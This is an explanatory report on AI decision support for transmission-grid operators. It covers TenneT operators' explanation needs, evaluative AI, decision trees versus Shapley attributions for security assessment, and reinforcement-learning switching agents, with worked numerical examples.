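| Trade-offs | What do I give up? | South takes two switching actions and North takes one. Reducing a plant's output by 50 MW takes none but costs €5,000. |
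| Confidence | How likely is this to work? | The split keeps the grid N-1 secure in 18 of 20 weather forecasts. |
| Similar past cases | What happened last time? | In March, in similar wind, an operator split South and line A peaked at 78 percent. |
| Inputs | What drove the model's choice? | Coastal wind output accounts for half of the score and planned maintenance for a quarter. |

The loadings, the contrast and most of the trade-offs come from load-flow calculations, which operators can repeat in their own study tool. But these calculations all use the same forecast, so an undeclared plant like the one in Koster's case would make them wrong.

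To give a contrast, the tool also needs the action the operator would have taken. The tool can predict this from past switching, or the operator can enter it. If the prediction is wrong, the tool explains why South is better than an option the operator wasn't considering.

A confidence figure needs a precise meaning. "90 percent" could mean that a recommended split works under 18 of 20 weather forecasts, which an operator can plan around. It could also be the model's score for its own choice, which may have little to do with how often the split works.

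Past cases suit people who decide by recognizing familiar situations, as experienced operators appear to do. But line B didn't fail in March, so the loadings measured that day don't show that the split would have held if the line had failed. The grid may also have changed since then.

The list of inputs comes from post-hoc attribution, a separate calculation that gives each input a share of the model's result. The list doesn't show whether the split works, but it can direct the operator to figures worth checking, in this case the coastal wind forecast. It may not help the operator find a plant wrongly entered at zero, because that input could receive almost no share. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) note in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* that such methods can expose a model that gives right answers for the wrong reasons.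 That is more useful to a developer who can retrain the model than to an operator with an overload expected at 14:00.

### What TenneT's operators looked for

The best evidence about what operators want comes from Koster, who spent two half-shifts with eight operators at TenneT. He couldn't hold formal interviews, so he asked operators to think aloud where possible and saved his questions for quiet moments. He spoke with four of them, two seniors and two regional operators.

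He started without a specific focus and did not ask operators to choose between types of explanation, so we have to infer their preferences from what they did and what they complained about.

One shortcoming he recorded was that forecasts showed a problem but not its cause. Operators worked out the cause themselves by comparing the forecast with the weather, the maintenance schedule, expected demand and electricity prices. Prices matter because many producers cut their output when they have to pay to generate, so a predicted overload may disappear without any action from operators.

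Knowing the cause of an overload matters because it can change the remedy. If a short peak in solar output will overload a line, the operator may decide to wait. If the cause is a plant producing more than it declared, calling the producer may be better than any switching.

In Koster's account of this monitoring, operators form a theory about what is happening and then look for data that would confirm or contradict it. They treat each problem as an open case, sometimes with notes on paper, and relate it to neighbouring substations and planned work. They test a theory mainly by running a study, to check their own choice as well as the software's output. Koster says they do this because they bear the responsibility.

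Senior and regional operators dealt with different problems. The seniors handled most congestion, looked for causes across the whole grid and decided which risks to accept. Regional operators mainly coordinated maintenance and switching in their own area, following set procedures and passing harder cases to a senior. For the split at South, a senior would probably want the loadings after each possible failure. The regional operator arranging the switching would probably care more about the order of the steps and whether anyone is working at the substation. Koster did not test this, but it follows from the division of work he observed.

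Three senior operators who were recorded using GridOptions also seemed interested in consequences, since they inspected the detailed loadings of the strategy they preferred. The tool's screens encourage this step, so it is weaker evidence than a spontaneous request, but it is consistent with what Marot and colleagues report about operators at RTE.

There is also some evidence that operators want explanations that contrast options and show trade-offs. Koster notes that operators consulted GridOptions to compare its options with their own judgement, and that the senior operator in his main case deliberately gave up N-1 security to end an overload. There is less evidence that operators want software to retrieve past cases for them. They relied on experience to read the grid map at a glance, but this doesn't show that they want such a feature.

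Attribution might be more useful for forecasts than for recommendations. Tirupati and Fu proposed showing how much prices and weather influenced ERCOT's forecast of large loads, which is close to the kind of cause TenneT's operators were looking for. But an attribution shows what influenced the model, which may not be what is happening on the grid.

Operators may also differ in how much they need to know. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) found that the eight senior users of GridOptions differed in how much transparency they needed. A design based on the average answer would give some of them too much detail and others too little.

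### How needs change as the problem gets closer

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports two think-aloud sessions with senior and regional operators at TenneT. These are very probably the same two half-shifts as in the thesis, so they don't add to the sample. The operators' decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was.

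| | Day-ahead | Intraday | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Time pressure | Low | Medium | High |
| Purpose of the work | Explore several possible congestion scenarios | Prepare a set of plans with different costs and risks | Find one plan that restores a safe state |

In real time, operators concentrated on the overload. They sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loadings on the central display, and Koster judged that additional strategic information would be counterproductive then. If line A were already loaded to 120 percent, an operator would need to see that splitting South reduces that load without overloading anything else, and a list of similar cases from March would be a distraction.

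At 10:00, with four hours left, the operator has time to consider the contrast with North and the cost of redispatch. A day ahead, it may be more useful to see that the overload appears only in forecasts with strong coastal wind. The operator could then prepare for that weather without committing to a split that may not be needed.

This scheme is based only partly on input from operators. Koster derived the detailed needs from imagined scenarios, which he developed with control-room experts and checked with data scientists and engineers at TenneT. Staff shortages and the demands of the job kept operators from taking part in the design evaluation. The case he documented in most detail was also a real-time emergency, so the day-ahead column is based on less direct observation.

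Time pressure also limits how much better explanations can help. Koster cites Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) for the finding that people rely more on AI suggestions when they have very little time. If this also applies to control rooms, operators who are short of time will depend more on the tool and read its explanations less carefully.

His mock-up would therefore let operators look at explanations earlier. They could select a plan in advance and follow its predicted effect through each forecast update, so they would see it weakening before the situation became urgent. Under the plan South, line A might be at 94 percent in the 10:00 forecast, 97 percent in the 11:00 forecast and 101 percent in the noon forecast. A TenneT researcher and the tool's lead engineer both liked the idea, but neither was an operator on shift.

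### What developers assume

Project descriptions often treat a need for explanations as established. CORDIS describes AI4Power, a European project on AI for grid operation, as a response to operators' reluctance to adopt methods they can't fully understand or trust. LF Energy, an open-source foundation, promises "explainable recommendations" from AINETUS, the software that grew out of AI4REALNET. These are reasonable design goals rather than findings from operators.

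According to CORDIS, AI4REALNET's first framework report describes how people make decisions in practice and sets out requirements for AI-based tools. A summary of the report, AI4REALNET's *Holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures*, lists formal use cases, performance indicators and a conceptual framework as the main outcomes. It specifies what the project would build and measure, but includes no requests from individual operators.

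The project's *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) groups its proposals for explainable AI into contrastive explanations, measures of each input's importance, and visualisations. These categories come from AI research, and an operator might sort explanations differently, for example by whether they help with a phone call to a producer.

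Leyli-abadi and colleagues go beyond explanation and list four ways AI can support an operator's thinking. Transparency means showing the reasons for an output. Exploration means letting the operator try out ideas, such as splitting North after all. Animation draws attention to something the operator might miss, such as a plant producing 70 MW more than it declared. Mirroring shows operators their own habits, such as choosing North in nine of the last ten cases.

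Exploration and animation fit Koster's observation that operators already test their ideas in studies and spend a lot of effort finding mismatches between forecasts and measurements. He suggests AI could compare the two continuously. There is much less evidence that operators want a tool to show them their own habits.

Research in other fields also gives reason to doubt that operators want to know how a model works internally. Theis and colleagues reviewed 48 articles on explainable and acceptable AI, with air traffic control as a main interest. They concluded that developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users need information about its results or behaviour. In Svensson's survey, one Nordic operator doubted that colleagues wanted to learn how algorithms work.

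Some requests from operators are more basic. The engineer who tested ACAT wanted substation names instead of bus numbers, which he had to translate. Explaining how the neural network produced its output would not have saved him that work.

### Evidence for and against several options

Computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different approach in 2023, which he called "evaluative AI". In Koster's summary, Miller argues that people who receive a recommendation with an explanation often ignore the explanation or trust it blindly. An evaluative tool presents evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one, and the person uses that evidence to test their own hypotheses.

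For the overload on line A, such a tool might show this:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Split North | One familiar switching action | Line C would reach 103 percent if line B failed |
| Split South | No loading above 94 percent after any single failure | Two switching actions, and not secure in 2 of 20 weather forecasts |
| Reduce a plant's output by 50 MW | Highest loading of 90 percent, with no switching | Costs €5,000 and requires arrangements with the producer |
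| Wait until noon | A newer forecast may show no overload | Leaves less time to arrange redispatch |

The approach could reduce under-reliance, because an operator who prefers North would see the problem with line C before ordering the split. It could also reduce over-reliance, since an operator inclined to accept South would see that it might fail in some weather. It also suits TenneT's operators, who already form a theory and look for evidence against it.

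The main drawback of comparing all the options is the time it takes. Suppose there are four options, each takes two minutes to study, and each has a 70 percent chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. Stopping at the first acceptable option takes just under three minutes on average, while comparing all four takes eight. The extra five minutes may be worthwhile at 10:00, when a better option could save €5,000, but not once line A is at 120 percent.

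Experienced operators may also be unwilling to make the full comparison. If they normally take the first option that works, as Greitzer and Podmore believe, a table of four options could slow them down without changing their choice. Some might just pick the top row, treating it as a recommendation.

The designers also still decide which evidence to include. According to Koster, GridOptions weighs line loadings against the number of switching moments, the extent of the changes and their distance from the current arrangement. Operators must also consider voltages, earthing and often redispatch. An option can look best in the table because the table omits its main drawback.

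Viebahn and colleagues consider GridOptions a form of evaluative AI because it gives evidence on a range of options, and they write that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The tool only partly fits Miller's idea of evaluative AI, because operators using the version Koster studied could not request a strategy based on their own ideas and had to evaluate those ideas separately.

The effect on reliance is also still a hypothesis. In the evaluation, all eight operators completed the tasks, some with help, but none used a single-recommendation version for comparison or was given an inferior proposal. The tests therefore show that operators can use a tool that presents several options, but not that it leads to better decisions.

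### Do explanations improve decisions?

Experiments outside grid operation suggest that explanations help people accept correct advice more than they help them reject wrong advice. In the clearest example, a drone-security experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy from 0.62 to between 0.71 and 0.74.

The software was right in 14 of 20 cases, so anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70. The apparent improvement among people with explanations brought them to about that score. They also gave up far more of their own correct judgements when the software was wrong.

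The other reliance experiments described earlier found a similar imbalance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* found that examples made people less likely to resist wrong advice, which is a reason for caution about showing operators similar past cases. But none of the participants in these experiments were choosing a remedy for an overloaded line, so the findings may not apply to grid operators.

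Explanations may not reliably increase trust; Theis and colleagues describe the evidence as inconclusive. They also report that telling users about a system's limits and possible failures can increase trust and acceptance, so designers need not hide these weaknesses.

Whether this imbalance is acceptable depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm its errors do. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of correct advice from 80 to 95 percent and acceptance of wrong advice from 50 to 70 percent. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the explanations help as long as the tool is right more than 57 percent of the time. But following wrong advice could easily be ten times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, since a bad switching order can do far more damage than a missed improvement. The tool would then have to be right more than 93 percent of the time for the explanations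 to help.

Showing operators the simulated consequences of a recommendation may work better than the explanations in these experiments. An attribution describes how the model reached its answer, so it can make a wrong answer look well founded. A load-flow study is calculated separately from the model, so it can reveal a bad recommendation. For example, if splitting South overloads line D, the operator will see line D above its limit.

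That helps only if the operator takes in the result. In the life-support experiments, students looked at the contradicting readings without noticing them. The grid screen should therefore make a violation hard to overlook, for example by placing the worst loading next to the proposal instead of in a table of several hundred lines.

A trial could test this by giving grid operators cases with two kinds of planted error. In some cases, the proposed split would overload another line, and the simulated loadings would show the overload. In others, the forecast would omit a running plant, so the loadings would look fine and only a comparison with live measurements would reveal the mistake. Each operator would work through both kinds of case, sometimes with the loadings alone and sometimes with the live comparison as well. If operators with only the loadings caught the first error but missed the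 second, the explanation would have made a bad forecast more convincing.

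## Is a readable model better than an explained black box for security assessment?

For an operator on shift, a small decision tree is probably more useful than a black-box model with an explanation, because the tree contains thresholds that the operator can check and act on. But black-box models are often more accurate, and a missed warning can leave the grid exposed to a blackout. Nobody seems to have tested which leads grid operators to better decisions.

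### Why learn from simulations?

Contingency analysis shows how power would flow once the grid has settled after a failure, but not whether the grid would survive the first few seconds. A short circuit makes generators speed up or slow down relative to one another, and if they drift too far apart, they can no longer run in step. Checking for this is part of dynamic security assessment and requires a time-domain simulation, which solves the grid's equations of motion in small time steps.

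*Selecting decision trees for power system security assessment* (Bugaje, Cremer and colleagues, 2021) reports that simulating 1,980 possible disturbances on the French transmission grid took 56 seconds on a computer cluster for one operating condition. That is fast enough for a single condition, but an operator planning for tomorrow might want to check every hour under 100 weather forecasts, and those 2,400 conditions would take 37 hours.

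The alternative is to run many simulations in advance and train a model on the results. Engineers generate thousands of operating conditions, simulate the same disturbance in each, and label each one secure or insecure. The model learns to predict the label from quantities known before the disturbance, such as voltages and flows. Each disturbance usually has its own model. The decision trees that Bugaje and colleagues built made a prediction in less than a hundredth of a second.

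Such a model can make two kinds of mistake. In a missed alarm, it predicts "secure" for a state that the grid would not survive. In a false alarm, it predicts "insecure" for a secure state, which may lead the operator to pay for unnecessary redispatch.

### Growing and reading a decision tree

Suppose engineers simulate the loss of a single line under 100 operating conditions, and the grid fails in 40 of them. For each condition, they record the flow on a major corridor and the grid's inertia (the energy stored in its spinning generators), measured in gigawatt-seconds (GWs).

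A tree-growing program tries many thresholds on both inputs and keeps the one that best separates secure from insecure cases. It often measures this with Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of insecure cases in a group. Impurity is 0 if all the cases are of one kind and 0.5 for an even mix. The 100 cases, 40 of them insecure, start with an impurity of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Of the 50 cases with a flow above 900 MW, 35 are insecure (impurity 0.42), and of the other 50, 5 are (0.18). Splitting the cases at 900 MW therefore lowers the average impurity to 0.30. If no other threshold lowers it further, the program uses this threshold for the first test.

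The program then repeats the search within each group. Among the high-flow cases, the best threshold is an inertia of 100 GWs, which leaves three end groups, or leaves:

| Flow | Inertia | Cases | Insecure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 900 MW | Any | 50 | 5 | Secure |
| Above 900 MW | 100 GWs or more | 14 | 1 | Secure |
| Above 900 MW | Below 100 GWs | 36 | 34 | Insecure |

The whole model is one rule, which predicts "insecure" if the flow exceeds 900 MW and inertia is below 100 GWs. It gets 92 of the 100 cases right, but six of its eight mistakes are missed alarms. Adding tests to the tree would remove some of these, but eventually the tree would start to fit chance patterns in these particular cases. Engineers therefore stop early or cut back branches, then measure accuracy on cases kept out of training.

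### Decision trees in power systems

The engineer Tom Dy Liacco first envisioned learned security assessment in the late 1960s, because simulation was too slow for real-time use. Wehenkel (1997) recounts this history in *Machine-Learning Approaches to Power-System Security Assessment* and describes a second motive from the mid-1980s, to gain insight into how the grid behaves.

One of Wehenkel's trees, for Brittany, has only three tests, so an operator could remember it after one reading. It estimates how much the region's safety margin, measured in extra demand it could serve, would shrink if Circuit 1 of an important line tripped. The tree first tests how much spare voltage support a certain power plant has, then whether Circuit 2 is in service. The estimated loss is 37 or 107 MW with Circuit 2 in service, depending on the plant's spare support, and 292 or 547 MW without it.

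The estimates were typically off by about 44 MW. Wehenkel calls this error almost negligible compared with a regional load of 5,000 to 7,700 MW, but it is nearly half the average loss of 98 MW.

A larger decision tree, built for the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, predicted whether the grid would stay stable after a fault in the James Bay corridor. The program selected 24 of 87 candidate inputs. The tree's first test combined the corridor's total flow with the number of voltage-support devices in service, which matched what the utility's engineers already believed. When 12 devices were in service, the tree predicted instability if the corridor carried more than 8,761 MW.

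Researchers have since used decision trees for corrective control and for deciding when to split a failing grid into islands, as well as for warnings, according to the review in *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding* (2020).

### Dividing the credit for one prediction

A neural network provides no such rule. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses one with 126,452 parameters for an 85-bus model of a Chinese regional grid. SHAP, the best-known post-hoc attribution method, calculates each input's share of such a model's prediction. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members.

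Suppose a network predicts these risks that the grid would not survive a disturbance:

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input (baseline) | 0.10 |
| High flow only | 0.40 |
| Low inertia only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The baseline is the model's average prediction over its training data. If flow comes first, it raises the risk by 0.30 (from 0.10 to 0.40). If it comes after inertia, it raises the risk by 0.60 (from 0.30 to 0.90). Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

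flow = ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.45

inertia = ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.35

The two shares add up to 0.80, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order of the inputs. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million orders, so the software uses a faster method than going through them all.

The shares don't show the joint effect of high flow and low inertia, which an operator might want to know. On their own, high flow adds 0.30 and low inertia adds 0.20. The remaining 0.30 arises only when they occur together, and the Shapley calculation splits it equally between them. *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI* (2021) describes an extension, called interaction values, that reports the joint part separately.

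In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Power Systems*, Hamilton, Stiasny and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions reflect the physics of the grid, using a grid with nine buses and three generators. They trained a model to predict the flow on each line from the output of two generators, while the third balanced the system. They then measured how fast each attribution changed as a generator's output changed. For one line, the attributions implied that an extra megawatt shifted the flow by 0.3613 MW if it came from the first generator and 0.6151 MW if it came from the second. The true values are 0.3613 and 0.6152 MW.

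This result is encouraging, but the case was easy because the relationship was linear and the two inputs varied independently. The mathematical proof relies on both conditions. Dynamic security is strongly nonlinear, and most quantities on a real grid move together.

### What can an operator do with each?

Both methods allow some checking against physics. An operator reading a decision tree could see if it predicted danger when the flow was low, and would be suspicious of it. With attributions, the same check requires plotting the values for many cases, as Hamilton and colleagues did. An engineer can reasonably do this before a tool goes into use, but it is too slow for an operator dealing with an overload.

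The tree is better for finding an action the operator can take. For example, if the corridor carries 960 MW and inertia is 85 GWs, the tree shows that the prediction would change if the operator lowered the flow by 60 MW or brought on generators with another 15 GWs of inertia.

The attributions contain no such target, and they can mislead operators. An operator who sees that flow accounts for 0.45 of a risk of 0.90 might expect a normal flow to reduce the risk to 0.45. According to the model, it would fall to 0.30. Restoring inertia instead would reduce the risk to 0.40, not the 0.55 obtained by subtracting inertia's attribution. Neither action alone is enough if the operator wants the risk below 0.20.

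An attribution can also direct attention to the wrong power plant, because it explains why a case is unusual, while the operator needs to know which plant's output to change. In one case from the nine-bus grid, generator 2 accounted for 82.6 MW of the difference between the predicted line flow and the average, and generator 3 for only 10.2 MW. But changing generator 3's output by 100 MW shifts the flow by about 62 MW, compared with 36 MW for generator 2. Generator 2 received the larger share because it was running far below its usual output.

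Even when an action meets a tree's threshold, the system may not be secure. In the example above, 5 of the 50 cases with low flow were insecure. Flow also varies with many other conditions in the training data, so lowering it through redispatch may produce a state unlike the low-flow cases from which the tree learned. Cremer, Konstantelos and colleagues built tree rules into software that chooses preventive and corrective actions, and they note in *Sample-derived disjunctive rules for secure power system operation* that moving from prediction to control brings its own difficulties. An operator should therefore simulate the new state before ordering the change.

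A wrong prediction is sometimes easier to spot in a decision tree than in an explained black box. If the tree predicts "secure" because the flow is 890 MW, the operator can see that the flow is only just below the threshold, or may know that the meter reads low. The operator can also notice that none of the tests involves the line that is out for maintenance today. Attributions could reveal that a black box's prediction depends on a suspect measurement, but they help less with a missed alarm, because a prediction close to the baseline may leave little to attribute.

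### Correlated inputs and unreadable trees

Neighbouring parts of a grid behave alike, so many measurements carry almost the same information. This causes trouble for both methods.

Suppose the model in the Shapley example also receives the flow at the other end of the corridor, which is practically the same number, so knowing either flow is as good as knowing both. Averaging over all six orders of the three inputs gives inertia 0.40 and each flow 0.20. Inertia now ranks first, although nothing on the grid has changed. Some versions of the method avoid this by treating inputs as independent, but they average over impossible states, such as a line with 900 MW at one end and 300 MW at the other.

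When two inputs to a decision tree are nearly identical, the training algorithm chooses one for the first test by a small margin, and a few new simulations can switch the choice to the other. An operator who has learned to watch for 900 MW on one line may find that the retrained tree uses a threshold of 870 MW on the neighbouring line instead. Both trees might be equally accurate, but the change would make the rule harder to learn and probably harder to trust. Wehenkel suggests grouping substations whose voltages move together and using each group's average voltage as an input, which would help with both methods.

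Trees also grow too large to read. Bugaje and colleagues consider a tree with 15 nodes (tests and leaves together) readable and one with 100 nodes not easily readable. By that standard, the Hydro-Québec tree is not easily readable, since its 57 tests and 58 leaves make 115 nodes, although its top few tests are still informative.

The number of trees is also a problem. With one 15-node tree for each of the 1,980 disturbances simulated for the French grid, the full set would have almost 30,000 nodes. Operators could not review them all during a shift, so they would realistically read only the trees that had just produced a warning, and not those that had wrongly failed to produce one.

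### How much accuracy does readability cost?

The more complex model does better in most published comparisons, but the margin varies widely. The figures for the 39-bus grid come from an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite.

| Test system | Simpler model | More complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Hydro-Québec grid (Wehenkel) | Tree with 57 tests: 95.7% correct | Neural network: 97.6% |
| IEEE 68-bus system (Bugaje and colleagues) | Tree with 15 nodes: F1 score 0.96 | Tree with 100 nodes: 0.975 |
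| New England 39-bus system | Tree imitating a neural network: 90% correct | The network: 95% |
| Chinese 85-bus system (Wang and colleagues) | Tree imitating a neural network: 75.0% correct | The network: 97.3% |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and counts missed and false alarms equally. The rows are not comparable because each study had its own grid, disturbances and definition of stability. The last two rows may also make trees look weaker than they are, since these trees learned to copy a network rather than learning directly from simulations. In the Hydro-Québec comparison, the correct answers came from limit tables that the utility's engineers drew up by hand, so the comparison shows which model copied those tables better.

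Kamwa, Samantaray and Joós (2012), in *On the Accuracy Versus Transparency Trade-Off of Data-Mining Models*, found that accuracy fell sharply when they replaced black boxes with readable rules. They used more than 60,000 cases, 90 percent of them from an actual power system, and the rules fell short of the 99.9 percent accuracy that the researchers consider necessary for a modern grid. The rules were "fuzzy", meaning they had gradual boundaries instead of sharp thresholds. Fuzziness probably did not cause the loss of accuracy, because in one of Wehenkel's tests, on French data, it reduced a tree's error rate from 3.3 to 1.3 percent.

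The newest black boxes need far fewer simulations. In *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*, Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026) used a network already trained on 100 million artificial datasets, which needs only some labelled examples from the grid being assessed. Its accuracy on the 68-bus system was 97.7 percent, with the secure and insecure classes weighted equally. With only 120 simulations per disturbance, it still outperformed a decision tree and five other models.

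Averages like these can hide poor results on individual disturbances. When one such model handled all 22 disturbances at once, it detected only 59 percent of the insecure cases for a disturbance that the grid nearly always survived. Arowolo and colleagues leave interpretability to future work and advise operators to validate the model's output before deciding.

Small differences in accuracy add up over a large grid. If the Hydro-Québec error rates applied to the 1,980 French disturbances, the tree would make about 85 mistakes each time it assessed them all, and the neural network about 48. A model with 99.9 percent accuracy would still make about two. The network is clearly better than the tree, but operators could not rely on either without further checks.

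Accuracy matters even more because missed alarms are so harmful. If a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one, a model should warn whenever the chance of insecurity exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. Every leaf in the three-leaf tree above has an insecure share higher than 5 percent, so the tree would have to warn all the time. Bugaje and colleagues assume that a missed alarm is only twice as bad as a false one, which makes small trees look better than they would under a higher ratio.

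### Small trees that imitate a neural network

One compromise is to let a neural network make the predictions and train a decision tree to reproduce them, so that the tree's rule can serve as the explanation. The rule is informative only if the tree and the network agree. With ordinary training on the 85-bus system, they agreed in just 76.1 percent of cases.

During training, Wang and colleagues penalised the network whenever a decision tree had to be deep to copy it, which pushed the network towards simpler decisions. They also gave the tree extra inputs taken from power-flow equations, such as the sine of a generator's angle, so that it could express nonlinear relationships in terms engineers know.

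| Penalty | Network correct | Tree correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak (0.001) | 97.1% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| Moderate (1) | 94.3% | 92.6% | 97.1% |
| Very strong (100) | 42.1% | 43.0% | 99.1% |

The moderate setting is an improvement, since the network loses less than three percentage points and the tree gains more than nine. At the very strong setting, the two models agree almost perfectly but are usually both wrong. Agreement therefore shows that the explanation matches the network, which is of little use if the network is wrong about the grid.

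The moderate result is also a reason to ask whether the network is still needed. The network beats its own tree by only 1.7 points, and in about 1 case in 34 the operator would see a rule that contradicts the network's prediction. A control room might reasonably give up those 1.7 points to have a single model that always shows the rule it used.

Wehenkel proposed a different combination in 1997. A decision tree first identifies the inputs that matter, and a neural network then uses only those to estimate how far the grid is from instability. The operator gets a short list of quantities to watch and a finer estimate than a tree can give, but still has no readable rule for the estimate.

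### Should anyone explain a black box?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build interpretable models from the start, because trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is just as accurate, and observes that most developers never try.

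Power-system researchers who favour post-hoc methods mainly reply that readable models lose accuracy, as Kamwa and colleagues measured, and that attributions are useful for more than justifying a single prediction. Hamilton and colleagues suggest using attributions to compare models, uncover biases, derive simpler operating rules and find where the training data need improvement. Rudin's objection has less force for these tasks because they are done by developers, who are not deciding on orders to the grid.

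*A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) notes that studies often treat high-scoring inputs as critical parts of the power system, although the scores describe only the model.

The accuracy comparisons don't settle the dispute. Rudin's claim is about what developers could achieve if they tried, so a poor result for one quickly built tree doesn't refute it. Bugaje and colleagues did try, and cut the average tree from 54 nodes to 30 while accuracy fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. But they compared trees only with other trees, so their result doesn't show that a readable model can match the best neural network.

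Grid security also differs from the fields that Rudin discusses, such as criminal justice, because an operator can have a disturbance simulated, while a judge can't compute whether a defendant will reoffend. If the model only selects cases for simulation, its false alarms waste little more than computing time, and an opaque model is easier to accept. The danger is that it will label an insecure case as secure, because nobody will then simulate that case. Engineers can look for such errors in a small decision tree by reading it before it goes into use. With a black box, they could regularly simulate a random sample of the "secure" cases, which would estimate the rate of missed alarms but not explain them.

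### Evidence from control rooms

A brief search found no experiment in which grid operators used either a decision tree or Shapley values to judge a security warning. Researchers in this field often assume that operators need or prefer readable models. Bugaje and colleagues report an 82 percent gain in interpretability, but this means only that the trees had fewer nodes, which doesn't show whether operators understood them better. TenneT's operators looked for causes, and a short rule about flow and inertia is probably closer to those than a ranking of a neural network's inputs.

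There is also little evidence of routine use. Wehenkel wrote in 1997 that there were no large-scale industrial applications yet, but expected some large power companies to start soon. Engineers at Hydro-Québec have since used decision trees to work out settings for automatic generator tripping, where no operator has to read the rule in real time. At ERCOT, attributions for the load forecast were still only a proposal.

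According to Arowolo and colleagues, one of the main obstacles to adoption is that learned models perform poorly when the grid's connections change. Making a model readable does not remove this weakness. It is especially troublesome for topology actions, because an operator who splits a busbar in response to a warning creates a grid that may not resemble any in the model's training data, and the model's next "secure" result could be worthless.

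## Will operators carry out switching actions they would not have chosen?

Operators will probably carry out some unfamiliar switching plans if they can confirm in time that a plan is safe and worth the effort. The evidence is indirect, because most studies asked people to judge plans in interviews and workshops, not to carry them out on shift. Most of the plans also came from optimisers, which search for a good plan afresh each time, rather than from agents trained to switch.

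### How an agent learns to switch

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent improves by trial and error. It tries an action in a simulator, receives a score called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that led to high rewards. RTE started a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, in which such agents operate a simulated grid.

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, describe the first competition, which had 100 participants and a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Every five simulated minutes, the agent could switch a line, rearrange a substation or do nothing, and the simulator computed the new flows. The agent had two steps to relieve an overloaded line before it disconnected. If that set off a cascade, the agent scored zero for the whole scenario. Otherwise, each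 line within its limit added this amount to the reward at every step:

1 − (current ÷ limit)²

Lowering a line's loading from 90 to 80 percent raises its contribution from 0.19 to 0.36, while lowering it from 30 to 20 percent raises the contribution only from 0.91 to 0.96. The agent therefore gains most by relieving the busiest lines.

It also learns to plan ahead, because it maximises the sum of future rewards:

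*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

The discount *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one action brings rewards of 10, 2 and 2 over the next three steps, and another brings 6, 9 and 9. With *γ* = 0.9, the discounted rewards total 13.4 for the first action and 21.4 for the second, so the agent learns to accept the weaker start. The organisers ran a "greedy" program that always took the action with the best immediate result, and it tended to get stuck in bad arrangements.

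*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* describes the winner of the 2022 competition, an agent trained with a version of AlphaZero, a program known for mastering chess and Go. At each step, the agent builds a tree of possible actions and their consequences, then chooses the most promising branch. It then updates its policy, the rule that suggests actions, to concentrate on the states and actions that turned out well. On a simulated grid with 118 substations, the agent combined with a redispatch optimiser had a survival rate of 82 percent, compared with 75 percent for redispatch alone, and cut redispatch costs by 60 percent.

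Learning explains only part of such results. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), a review of a later competition, reports that a simple expert system that simulated a fixed list of 200 actions took second place in one track. Every team limited its choice to at most 1,000 single actions, and the learned agents also simulated their best candidates before acting. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, found that a reliable switching agent needed some rules from grid experts in addition to reinforcement learning.

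The competitions also simplified the operator's job. The first one included no equipment failures, so its agents had no reason to learn N-1 security.

### Why a good combination can look wrong

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) notes that operators mostly find remedies from experience, and NESO describes the search for better topologies in Great Britain as entirely manual. People who search this way can easily miss combinations in which each step looks bad on its own.

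*Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization* (Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke, 2026) gives an example with two overloaded parallel lines between two parts of a grid. Opening one line shifts its power onto the other and worsens the other's overload, but opening both forces the power onto other routes and can end the congestion. An operator who tests one switch at a time would reject the idea after the first test.

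Optimal plans fairly often include switching actions that would not be chosen individually, at least on synthetic grids. Among 107 optimal plans with two switching actions, 28 contained an action that would have raised costs by itself, even after redispatch was adjusted for it. In 18 of the plans, neither action appeared in the best single-action plan.

*Transmission Topology Optimization using Accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) reports the same effect on a real European grid with ToOp, an optimiser from Elia Group. The worst overloads after a single failure added up to 1,269 MW across the grid. ToOp found no single split or disconnection that helped, but two splits together lowered the total to 163 MW.

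These results come from optimisers, but the same physics applies to a learned agent. An agent that maximises long-run reward can learn such a pair of switching actions, whereas the greedy program would reject the first one.

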